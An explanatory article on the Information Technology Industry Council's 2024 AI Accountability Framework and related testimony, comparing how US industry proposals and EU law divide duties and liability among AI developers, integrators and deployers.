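# The Information Technology Industry Council's AI Accountability Framework

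## ITI's position before the framework and Rob Strayer's 2023 Senate testimony

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of technology companies. In mid-2024 it published an 11-page AI Accountability Framework, which lists seven practices for companies that build or use artificial intelligence. ITI offered these practices to lawmakers as a model. The framework builds on positions ITI had taken since 2021, first in policy papers and then in testimony to Congress in the fall of 2023.

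Rob Strayer, then ITI's executive vice president of policy, wrote in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (2023) that ITI's members make hardware, software, semiconductors and network equipment, and sell internet and cybersecurity services. In a written answer in the official hearing record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he added that ITI "primarily represents large technology sector companies" and that small businesses matter to those companies as customers.

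How duties are divided matters to a large company that sells an AI model to smaller ones, because rules for developers bind the seller, while rules for users bind its customers. ITI's members both build and use AI, so they have some interest on both sides. Still, a company whose model ends up in thousands of other firms' products has good reason to prefer duties placed on users.

### Roles, accountability and liability

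The "AI value chain" is the series of companies an AI model passes through, from the one that builds it to the one that uses it on or for people. A developer designs, trains or builds the model or system. An integrator builds another company's model into its own product or adapts it for a particular use. A deployer, which may be a company or a public body, puts the system to use. For example, a company that trains a language model is the developer, a software firm that turns the model into a tool for screening job applications is the integrator, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with the tool is the deployer. A single company can hold more than one role.

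Accountability means being answerable for stated duties, such as keeping records of risks or telling applicants that software scored them. A law may enforce those duties, or the company may only have promised to observe them. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate an applicant for harm, such as when the tool wrongly rejects them. A supermarket could owe damages even if it kept perfect records, and it could break a voluntary promise without owing the applicant anything.

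### ITI's papers of 2021 and 2022

ITI's 2021 Global AI Policy Recommendations had four pillars, which Strayer listed as innovation and investment, public trust, security and privacy, and global engagement. According to ITI's *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022), a main tenet of the recommendations was that developers, industry and policymakers share responsibility for trust in AI. That summary uses "industry" without distinguishing companies that adapt a model from those that use it.

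The 2022 paper is more exact, defining a developer as the entity that produces an AI system and a deployer as the entity that decides the purpose and means of its use and puts it into operation. ITI noted that people sometimes call a deployer a "provider", which can cause confusion because the EU's AI Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and supplies it under its own name. ITI defined accountability as a commitment by organizations to keep their systems working properly throughout their life and to demonstrate responsible development through their actions, a definition that includes no duty to compensate anyone.

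Before the framework, ITI said little about integrators and gave them no duties of their own. It listed "AI System Integrator" in a stakeholder chart that it modeled on an international standard, and a second chart included integrators among the possible audiences for information about a system. ITI also described the integrator's situation without using the term, noting that a developer's system can become part of another product that a different entity deploys.

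ITI already thought that when general-purpose AI (tools with no single intended purpose) was put to a high-risk use, the deployer of the finished product was best placed to meet transparency requirements. A high-risk use is one that can seriously affect people's safety, rights or access to such things as work or credit. ITI reasoned that the original developer would not know the context, the input data or the groups affected. That is true, but the deployer also lacks some relevant knowledge, because it did not choose the training data or run the developer's tests. On disclosure, ITI asked only that the developer's terms of sale not forbid it. It also wanted transparency requirements to apply only after deployment.

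In the paper, ITI made one concession to people affected by AI decisions by supporting a way for users to request clear information about a decision that harmed their fundamental rights and, where appropriate, to challenge it.

### Strayer's testimony of September 12, 2023

In April 2023, Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, who led the Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, wrote to technology companies about their use of a federal risk-management framework. ITI replied in June. On September 12, the subcommittee heard four witnesses on transparency, including Strayer, a former State Department official for cyber policy, who spoke for ITI.

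Strayer's written testimony began with the risks of getting regulation wrong. He cited estimates that AI would add $14 trillion to $25 trillion to the world economy. He warned that broad and prescriptive rules could cause the United States to lose its lead to competitors, since open-source models and cheaper computing would let innovators leave "jurisdictions with stifling regulations." He wrote that much of the recent conversation had been about accountability, and that innovation and investment deserved at least as much attention.

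He then asked lawmakers to judge risk by the particular use of AI. Under this risk-based approach, duties depend on how much harm a use could do, not on the technology itself. In his view, some applications do not harm people, so there is no reason to regulate them. At the hearing, he contrasted the highest-risk uses with software that predicts the next word in an email.

Once lawmakers had identified a risk, Strayer wanted them to check whether existing law already dealt with it. He named these bodies of law:

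| Existing law | Harm it could address, in Strayer's view |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property law, especially the Copyright Act of 1976 | Copyrighted material in training data; rights in AI-generated content |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | AI-enabled misrepresentation and harmful content |
| Product liability under common law | Physical injury from products that contain AI |
| First Amendment case law and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act | Issues of AI-generated content and free expression |
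| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related laws | Bias, discrimination and other civil rights harms |
| Privacy rules for particular sectors, such as the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act | Privacy harms, including inaccurate data |

Some items on the list are odd choices. The First Amendment and Section 230 mostly protect speakers and online services from legal claims, so they are as likely to block a remedy as to provide one. Product liability, as Strayer described it, covers physical injury, so someone denied a loan because of a faulty model would have to rely on a different law in the table.

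Strayer wrote that new legislation made sense only where existing law failed to cover a specific harm or covered it badly. He already saw such a gap in privacy, where ITI wanted a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. But ITI had objected to the mandatory algorithm evaluations and impact assessments in an earlier privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system could harm, how, and what the company has done about it. ITI thought the requirement was premature and so broad that it might have covered all algorithms, including many that nobody would call AI.

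Strayer pointed to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) as a first step. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published the voluntary framework in January 2023. It organizes a company's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. This involves assigning internal responsibilities, choosing ways to measure a system's performance, evaluating it for bias, collecting feedback after release and planning for incidents. Strayer asked policymakers to study how companies were adopting the framework, and ITI had encouraged the administration to explore its use in federal contracts.

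He also wrote that the AI RMF captured much of what companies were already doing. This makes it easy to accept, but is also a reason to doubt how much it would change by itself. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Senate Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety and Data* (2023), a statement to the same hearing from a think tank that also favored the AI RMF, warned that it was "not a silver bullet."

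Strayer's next condition was that lawmakers find out which international standards existed, and whether they were adequate, before adopting new requirements. He argued that nobody could implement regulation properly without agreed ways to measure and evaluate models. At the time, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still working on their standard for managing AI within an organization.

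On transparency, Strayer largely repeated the 2022 principles. He said companies should disclose an AI system, in plain language and with its known limitations, when it interacts directly with people or plays a significant role in a decision. Deployers were responsible for this disclosure, and developers had to ensure that their terms of sale did not prohibit it. ITI now also supported sharing information along the value chain. Strayer opposed any rule that would force a company to reveal source code, because that could expose trade secrets and help malicious actors manipulate the system. The testimony omits the user's right to challenge a harmful decision, which ITI had backed a year earlier.

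### What Strayer said about liability and integrators

Strayer's written testimony mentions liability only once, in a reference to product liability. He divided responsibilities between developers and deployers according to "their role and function in the AI value chain," and did not name integrators.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Hickenlooper asked how to hold people who use AI maliciously accountable. Strayer answered that this would take cooperation among law enforcement agencies and enforcement of existing laws. He added that small businesses and people only experimenting might face a lower standard of risk management than companies planning a massive commercial release. He did not discuss who should pay when an ordinary system built with good intentions causes harm.

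Strayer's written reply to Senator Ted Cruz comes closest to addressing the integrator's position. Drafts of the EU's AI Act would have applied high-risk duties to foundation models, the large general models that other companies adapt. Strayer wanted those duties to apply only where someone implements such a model in a high-risk use. He supported "a balanced allocation of responsibilities across the value chain" so that whoever implements the model could comply. The implementer is often an integrator, though he did not use the term. He presumably meant that developers would have to give implementers some information or help, but he did not specify what.

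Strayer did not announce an accountability framework at the hearing or in his written replies to Cruz and Senator Peter Welch. But he told Hickenlooper in writing that ITI had responded to a Commerce Department request for comments on AI accountability policy.

### Victoria Espinel's case for legislating now

Victoria Espinel testified alongside Strayer for BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents much the same industry as ITI and whose members include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce. She advised Congress, "Do not wait." BSA had published its own guide to good practice in 2021, but she told the senators that such documents "are not enough, and legislation is needed."

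In the Senate Commerce Committee's record, she says the law should require companies to run risk-management programs, carry out annual impact assessments for high-risk uses and publicly certify that they have done so. High-risk uses were those that determine someone's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, health care, insurance or access to public places. She thought the AI RMF could serve as a basis for the programs but was not sufficient as a voluntary tool.

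Like Strayer, Espinel distinguished developers from deployers, and for a similar reason. A developer can describe its training data but generally cannot see what a buyer does with the system. A bank using it for loan decisions knows how it works in practice, what human oversight it has and whether customers complain. Espinel's conclusion was firmer than Strayer's. She said both developers and deployers should have legal obligations, and told Cruz that a developer's assessment would generally cover the system's intended use, its known limitations, the likely high risks and the steps taken against them, the type of training data and the results of evaluation before sale. Strayer's testimony has no comparable list for developers.

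BSA's proposal was milder than "legislation now" may suggest, because companies' own staff would conduct the assessments, partly to protect trade secrets. Another witness, Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University, wanted more outside checking. He asked Congress to require documentation of training data that a trusted third party could verify, much as auditors verify financial statements (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

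### The argument for reviewing existing law first

Others shared Strayer's preference for a review first. Senator Todd Young said that existing law would address the vast majority of concerns, though not all, and Cruz proposed a pause before regulating. Their approach guards against two agencies imposing conflicting duties for the same harm, and against hurried definitions that cover ordinary software, as ITI believed the privacy bill's did.

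Speed is another difficulty. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, wrote to the subcommittee that some systems change weekly or even daily, so a mandatory audit could be obsolete before it was finished. Cruz compared impact assessments with federal environmental reviews, whose reports average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years. Espinel replied that a law could limit an AI assessment to a short, fixed set of information. That seems a fair answer to Cruz's comparison, though not to Thierer's point about constant updates.

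The argument is weakest when nobody notices the harm. Espinel described an algorithm that hospitals used to find patients in need of urgent care. It estimated their needs from past health spending. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were just as sick. A research team found the pattern, but an individual patient would have had little chance of noticing it. Civil rights law may well forbid such a result, but patients can't bring a claim if they don't know about it. When Cruz asked why Congress needed new rules, Espinel answered that existing laws do apply to AI, and that an assessment helps a company discover that its system may be violating one.

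People who favor a review of existing law may also disagree about what that law allows. Strayer counted the Federal Trade Commission Act among the laws that could deal with AI harms. Cruz urged a review, but in the same statement he called the commission's investigation of OpenAI "a clear abuse of authority" and said the commission would need new authority from Congress to police AI. A court or Congress would have to resolve that dispute, because a review of statutes cannot.

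Strayer set no deadline for the review and named no agency to conduct it. With the added wait for international standards, the delay has no obvious end. In the meantime, the laws in his table generally would not distinguish between developers and deployers, so the division of duties he wanted would depend largely on contracts. A small deployer that buys from a large developer may have little say over those contracts. The review is sensible, but making legislation wait for it is harder to defend. BSA had encouraged agencies to look for gaps in their authority while it asked Congress to act, and Strayer did not explain in his testimony why both could not happen at the same time.

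### November 2023

ITI preferred a review but was open to some legislation. On November 15, a bipartisan group introduced a bill on transparency and accountability for the highest-impact uses of AI (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill*, 2023). ITI's president, Jason Oxman, welcomed the bill's risk-based approach (Office of Senator John Thune, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*). He asked lawmakers to define high risk by how the technology is used rather than by sector, much as Strayer had in September.

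The day before, Courtney Lang, ITI's vice president of policy for trust, data and technology, had testified about AI in communications to a House subcommittee. Lang (2023) introduced herself as the director of ITI's AI Futures Initiative, a group of technical and policy experts from member companies working on emerging AI policy questions. ITI was therefore developing its AI policy with staff from the companies whose duties were under discussion.

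## The 2024 framework and its division of responsibilities

Cate Burgan covered the framework's mid-2024 release for MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. ITI and NIST planned a joint online event on AI accountability for July 30, with speakers from IBM and Accenture's federal business, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *ITI and NIST Virtual Event* (2024). This account of the framework relies on Burgan's article and ITI's filings to federal agencies, and the framework itself may divide responsibilities in more detail than those sources do.

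The framework had close precedents, although Burgan called it "first-of-its-kind". BSA had published its guide in 2021, and ACT | The App Association, another technology trade group, published its *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* in May 2024. ACT's framework defines roles along the value chain. Its general rule is that whoever has the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have both the responsibility and the incentive to do so. ITI's practices cover responsibility, but Burgan reports nothing in them about incentives.

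### The seven practices

ITI calls the seven practices a baseline that developers and deployers should follow and, it says, already do. Burgan's list does not assign each practice to a role, but ITI (2024) had explained in comments to NIST that February how it thought the work should be divided. The developer chooses the training data and runs the tests, so it should manage the risks of the model itself. The deployer decides what the system is for, so it should assess the risks of that use, once the developer has supplied the necessary information. ITI wrote that integrators "also have a role to play" but did not describe that role.

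Risk and impact assessment is first on the list. A company should start it early and continue throughout development. In practice, this means recording whom a system could harm and revisiting that record when the system changes. Under the division of responsibilities ITI gave NIST, the developer would assess the model and the deployer would assess the particular use. ITI had objected to mandatory impact assessments in the federal privacy bill, so it had become more favorable to assessments, though only as a recommendation.

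Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), the developer should test it for vulnerabilities and fix any it finds. One method is red-teaming, in which a team attacks the model to see how it fails. ITI's examples include writing malicious prompts, trying to extract training data, and training the model further (fine-tuning) so that it misbehaves. The team could include company employees who did not help build the model. ITI warned NIST that red-teaming alone cannot measure the harm a system may do to society once people use it.

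Companies should also document their systems and share the information with others in the value chain. A deployer might need to know what data the developer used, how it dealt with bias, the model's purpose and limits, and how the developer measured its capabilities. Several ITI members publish such information in "model cards", which are short descriptions of a model. ITI did not think a card was necessary or prudent in every case, and it warned that details of data and algorithms could help attackers or expose private information. The concern is fair, but it leaves the developer to judge how much to withhold. When NIST drafted guidance on powerful models that people could misuse, ITI asked it to list what organizations should disclose and to whom, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*.

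Under the practice on explanation and disclosure, users should have a basic understanding of an AI system and know when they are interacting with one. This would fall mainly to the deployer, which often deals with users directly. In its comments on generative AI, ITI had supported disclosure where the content might mislead someone, as a photorealistic image could. It suggested explaining how the system works, its main limitations and whether the user can opt out.

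Under the framework, training data should be secure, accurate, relevant, complete and consistent. The developer would do most of this work, along with any integrator that trains the model further. Accuracy alone is a limited safeguard, because a company's hiring records can accurately document biased decisions.

Security by design means building in protections from the start instead of adding them after an attack. ITI pointed NIST to existing federal guidance on secure software and cybersecurity, which companies could reuse for AI. Developers and integrators would presumably do most of this work because they write the software, but an employer that connects a tool to its personnel files has to secure that connection too.

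The last of the seven practices is to appoint AI risk officers and train staff who use or interact with AI. This makes sense for every role, and it may be the most useful practice for a small deployer with no engineers, since an employee who understands a tool's limits can overrule a bad result. Burgan does not report what powers a risk officer would have, such as the authority to stop a release.

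None of the seven practices on Burgan's list deals specifically with what happens after release, such as monitoring, reporting incidents or withdrawing a faulty system. ITI had, however, told NIST that companies can monitor a system in use to catch new problems.

### High-risk uses and frontier models

ITI told NIST that evaluations and audits should fit the level of risk and the context, so that high-risk uses get adequate protection and useful low-risk ones aren't held back. In red-teaming, a company can attack just the model or test the whole system, including the data pipeline, the user interface and the processes around them. ITI thought the wider test might help in particularly high-risk cases. In hiring, for example, an online form might drop foreign qualifications before the model reads the application, and a test of the model alone would miss that.

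According to Burgan, the framework sets out steps for high-risk uses, "including for frontier AI models." Whether a use is high-risk depends on what someone does with the system, but a frontier model is defined by its unusual capabilities, and its developer has to test it before anyone has chosen a use. The testing practice is therefore an exception to the principle in Strayer's testimony that lawmakers should judge AI by its use. The exception seems sensible because a developer can't foresee every use of a general model, and a flaw in the model can spread to all the products that other companies build on it.

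The exception needs a definition. ITI told NIST that people understood "frontier model" in several ways and asked for guidelines on setting risk thresholds. Burgan mentions no threshold in the framework. If there is none, each developer decides for itself whether its model is a frontier model.

When ITI released the framework, developers also faced some legal pressure to test their models. A 2023 executive order directed developers of the most powerful "dual-use" models to give the Commerce Department their red-teaming results, and ITI observed that this made red-teaming "de facto mandatory" for them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

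### One job application and three companies

Suppose a developer sells a general language model. A software firm trains it further on old hiring records and builds it into a tool that scores job applications. An employer buys the tool and interviews only people with high scores. The tool marks applicants down for gaps in their work history, and a woman who spent four years caring for her children gets no interview.

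BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* treats software firms that connect a developer's model to an application as a separate kind of company, called integrators. These firms are easy to overlook if a law or policy names only developers and deployers. Some integrators only connect the model, while others fine-tune or modify it first. BSA says an integrator generally knows what it changed, but usually cannot directly see how the developer built the model or how the deployer uses the finished product.

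The table applies ITI's practices to the screening tool, along with BSA's account of what each company knows. The software firm's duties are an inference, because ITI's comments to NIST list none for integrators.

| Company | What it knows | What it usually cannot see | What it would do under ITI's practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | The original training data, its own test results and the model's known limits | The software firm's changes and the employer's use of the scores | Assess and document the model; test it before release if it is a frontier model |
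| Software firm (integrator) | The hiring records it used and how it built the scoring | The model's original training and the employer's applicants | Assess and secure the tool; check the hiring records; pass documentation to the employer |
| Employer (deployer) | The job, the applicants, the complaints and who gets an interview | How the other two companies trained the model | Assess this use; tell people about the tool; train recruiters |

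In this example, the software firm most likely introduced the fault when it chose the hiring records and turned them into scores. The developer might never learn that anyone was using its model for hiring. The employer could notice that few parents reach the interview stage, but it would struggle to find out why unless the software firm told it about the old records. If ITI's sharing practice only covered information passing from the developer to the deployer, it would leave out the company that knows most about the problem. Burgan describes the practice as covering others "in the AI value chain," which is broad enough to include the software firm, but the firm's specific duties remain unclear.

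BSA is not much more specific about integrators. It wants lawmakers to recognize them and give them duties that fit their role, but does not list those duties. It gives a much fuller list of the tasks that deployers are best placed to do, including adding human oversight, reviewing outputs and receiving complaints. BSA argues that dividing duties by role protects consumers better, because each company handles the risks it can identify. This is persuasive for the employer's own choices, such as the score it requires for an interview, but less so for a fault that came from its supplier.

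Roles can also shift. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a chapter of a federal report on AI accountability, notes that a deployer may fine-tune a model itself. If the employer retrained the tool on its own staff records, it would gain some of the knowledge that the software firm had, and it would make sense for the employer to take on some of the responsibility.

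The disclosure practice may not cover the applicant, because it concerns "end-users" and the end user of a screening tool could well be the recruiter who reads the scores. A generous reading would include the applicant. Even then, none of the seven practices in Burgan's summary gives her a way to challenge the decision, though ITI (2022) had supported providing one.

The summary also does not cover compensation or how the three companies should divide any damages a court awarded. The applicant would have to rely on existing law, such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The companies' documents could help her prove a claim, but she would first have to suspect that the tool was at fault and then find a way to obtain the documents.

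### Auditability and independent audits

The framework introduces what Burgan calls "the concept of auditability, where an organization retains documentation of risk assessments." The stated purpose is to make AI systems more transparent. By this definition, a company is auditable if it keeps its own records, even if no outsider audits them.

Such records are worth having because without them nobody could reconstruct what the software firm knew when it sold the screening tool. The duty is also easy to meet, and keeping a written record may make a company think harder about its decisions. But the duty to keep a record does not oblige a company to show it to anyone or to act on it. The software firm could have found the problem with career gaps, recorded it, sold the tool anyway and still satisfied the definition.

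A firm that assesses its own AI system has an interest in a good result, and it chooses both the questions and the evidence. A regulator or customer who reads only the firm's records cannot easily tell a careful assessment from a superficial one. An independent auditor could ask to see the assessment and run tests that the firm had not thought of or had preferred to avoid. The case for outside checks is especially strong for frontier models, because a developer's mistake can spread to many products and few outsiders have the access to find it.

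In its comments to NIST, ITI said internal audits, assessments and certifications could build trust and drive change inside a company. It also pointed out that there was not yet "a mature cadre" of AI red-teamers to do external testing, which was a reasonable objection to requiring outside tests of every system in 2024. An unskilled auditor could give false comfort, and auditors need oversight, especially if the companies they examine choose and pay them. However, a shortage of auditors is a reason to train more and begin with the riskiest systems. Companies could also keep their records in a form that outsiders can check later, which would bring ITI's use of "auditability" closer to its ordinary meaning.

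Some large developers have since accepted outside checks in principle. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan that includes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### NTIA's report of March 2024

In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, and ITI submitted some. NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* on March 27, 2024, a few months before ITI released its framework.

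Like ITI's framework, NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) distinguishes developers from deployers, recognizes that they control different things, and calls for better information about AI systems. But it treats information as an input to accountability rather than accountability itself. Its "accountability inputs" include both better information and independent evaluations of how systems perform and how companies govern them. Under its recommendations, those who build and use AI should then be answerable for the results.

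Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) lists several measures that NTIA proposed. They include a "nutrition label" for AI systems, covering training data, limitations and appropriate uses, and registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. NTIA also recommended funding evaluation work and studying how liability rules could determine who answers for harm.

The registries could matter most to the woman in the example. If they were public, she might learn that the employer used a screening tool and that other applicants had reported problems with it. Under ITI's practices, she would depend on what the employer chose to disclose. NTIA recommended examining liability, but did not decide who should pay her or how a court should divide the blame among the software firm and the other two companies. It did treat liability as part of accountability, whereas Burgan's summary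 of the framework does not mention it.

### Voluntary practices as a base for law

Critics had objected to voluntary accountability before ITI published its framework. In June 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, told NTIA that accountability practices would have "no meaningful impact" without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies (CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023)). It wanted mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications. AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a set of proposals from the same year, accused industry leaders of favoring approaches that put the burden of accountability on people already harmed. Like Strayer, AI Now wanted to start with existing law, but it called for vigorous enforcement immediately.

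A further objection is that ITI's practices describe what its members say they already do. ITI's Courtney Lang said that the framework details practices that developers, deployers and integrators "are taking". Oxman (2023), in *Written Statement of Jason Oxman*, had likewise told senators how members were reducing the risks of high-impact uses. Members can adopt a standard they already meet without changing what they do, and such a standard can make current practice look sufficient. It is also unclear how many members meet it. In February 2024, ITI wrote that "several" companies were using tools such as model cards, which could mean a small minority of its membership.

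ITI presents the framework as a starting point, which Lang called "a guide that policymakers can build on" as they consider how to govern AI. It could help them, since lawmakers are more likely to write workable rules if they know what companies can do. A law based on the seven practices would bind firms that currently do less than ITI's members. It would also let a regulator act against a company that skipped an assessment, which it cannot do under a voluntary framework. But lawmakers would have to add the parts that companies have most reason to resist, including outside checks, penalties and a remedy for people like the rejected applicant, and ITI's list gives them little help with these.

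Policy on frontier models has already begun to move away from the voluntary approach. In August 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) reported that three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. In December, ITI (2026) proposed its own federal framework on frontier AI safety, which it presented as "a unified regulatory approach."

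## How EU law divides duties and liability

The European Union chose binding rules for AI at about the time ITI published its framework. The AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024, sets duties, backed by fines, for companies that supply or use AI. It also covers companies outside Europe if they sell AI systems there or if people in the EU use their systems' output, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text. Many of ITI's members presumably have to follow the Act.

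These fines do not compensate anyone. When the EU's AI Office fines a company, the money goes into the EU budget. Someone harmed by an AI system must seek compensation under other laws, such as those on defective products or discrimination.

### Providers and deployers

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates. Others have uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and credit. The employment uses include screening CVs, according to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software.

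Most duties fall on the provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires a provider to meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, keep documentation, register the system and correct faults. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a "conformity assessment", a procedure for showing that it meets the requirements.

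The provider of a hiring tool checks its own work instead of using an outside auditor, much as it would under ITI's idea of auditability. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. However, a regulator can require the provider of a hiring tool to prove that the system complies.

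Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if the system appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. It must also tell people when a system on the Annex III list helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

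Article 27 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be harmed and how, what human oversight there will be, and how people can complain, and then send the results to a regulator. An ordinary private employer does not have to do this, although data protection law may require a separate assessment. ITI's voluntary advice to assess risks is not limited to these deployers, so it covers more companies than Article 27 does.

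### General-purpose models and the missing integrator

Companies that supply general-purpose models have duties regardless of how their customers use the models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must document how they trained and tested a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risks". Trade secrets remain legally protected.

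The final Act largely follows the approach Strayer wanted for foundation models, since a general model does not become a high-risk system merely because it could screen job applicants. But Article 53 adds lighter duties that apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model, and it requires more disclosure from developers than ITI asked for in 2022.

The Act has no category called "integrator". Its definition of "operator" includes providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and the representatives of foreign providers. The closest term is "downstream provider", which appears in the title of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* and refers to a company that integrates a general-purpose model into its own AI system. ITI described integrators to NIST in similar terms.

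Lawyers still find the distinction useful. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), for example, divides the Act's duties among foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. But under the Act, an integrator that sells a high-risk tool under its own name is the tool's provider and has all of a provider's duties. These are the most extensive duties in the Act, though ITI wrote less about integrators than about the other companies.

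### How a company becomes a provider

A company can also become a provider without having built the system. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which this can happen:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

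An employer that buys a screening tool and retrains it heavily could become its provider in the second way. The third way might apply to an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants. A small business could take on a provider's duties this way without realizing it.

Once the role has shifted, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it has to help its successor. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific, requiring the original provider to hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing where the new provider needs these things to comply. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot to judge job applicants, but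 it also gives every seller of a general-purpose system a reason to put such a ban in its terms, whether or not it expects customers to obey.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including its model supplier, on the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement is close to the "balanced allocation of responsibilities" that Strayer had requested.

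A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) pointed out that it was unclear what counted as a "substantial" modification, or how much fine-tuning would make a company the provider of the general-purpose model itself. On fine-tuning, the European Commission's *General FAQ* now explains that companies that modify a model take on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

### Fines and dates

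The maximum fine for using AI in a way the Act prohibits is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches, it is €15 million or 3%, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). The higher figure applies, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, except that small and mid-sized companies face the lower one. For a breach in the second category, a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, and a small software firm with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. The Omnibus added fines for breaching the duties to help new providers and to agree terms with suppliers.

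The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties under Articles 25 to 27 were postponed too. Article 53 already applies to new general-purpose models.

The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. This supports Strayer's argument for settling standards first, and Oxman had likewise asked senators to rely on international standards. But the EU set a new deadline, which Strayer had not done.

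The delay may also last beyond the new dates. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change, but private employers could keep using an old screening tool indefinitely.

### Compensation for harm

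The main new law on compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market after December 8 of that year, a date the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from December 9.

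The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use professionally. Suppose a software firm builds a general model into a tool that ranks hospital patients by urgency, and a patient is injured because the tool ranked her too low. She could claim against the software firm as the tool's manufacturer. If a defect in the general model made the tool defective, she could also claim against the model's developer as the maker of a component. A court could hold either company liable for the whole amount, and neither could exclude its liability to her by contract.

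She would normally have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury. But if she showed that her claim was plausible, a court could order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company failed to do so, the court would presume that the tool was defective. It would also presume a defect if she showed that the tool did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help her win damages, even though the Act does not provide for them.

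The developer could defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the software firm's design. The hospital would not be liable under the directive merely for using the tool, though it might be under national law. As in Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to claim compensation from someone whose fault led an AI system to cause harm. Unlike the product liability rules, it could have helped some victims of discrimination. A&O Shearman wrote in February 2025 that the European Commission had "parked" the proposal. The Commission later withdrew it.

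### The rejected job applicant under EU law

EU law would protect the applicant with the four-year career gap better than ITI's framework does, at least once the high-risk duties apply. The developer of the general model would have to tell the software firm about the model's capabilities and limits. The software firm most likely caused the problem, and as the tool's provider it would need procedures to detect, prevent and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination.

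The employer would have to tell the applicant that the tool helped decide her case, which removes the doubt about whether she counts as an "end-user" under ITI's practices. A recruiter would need the authority to overrule a low score. If the employer found that the tool discriminated illegally, this could count as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The employer would then have to inform the software firm and the regulator immediately. The applicant could complain to a regulator and, under Article 86, ask the employer for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

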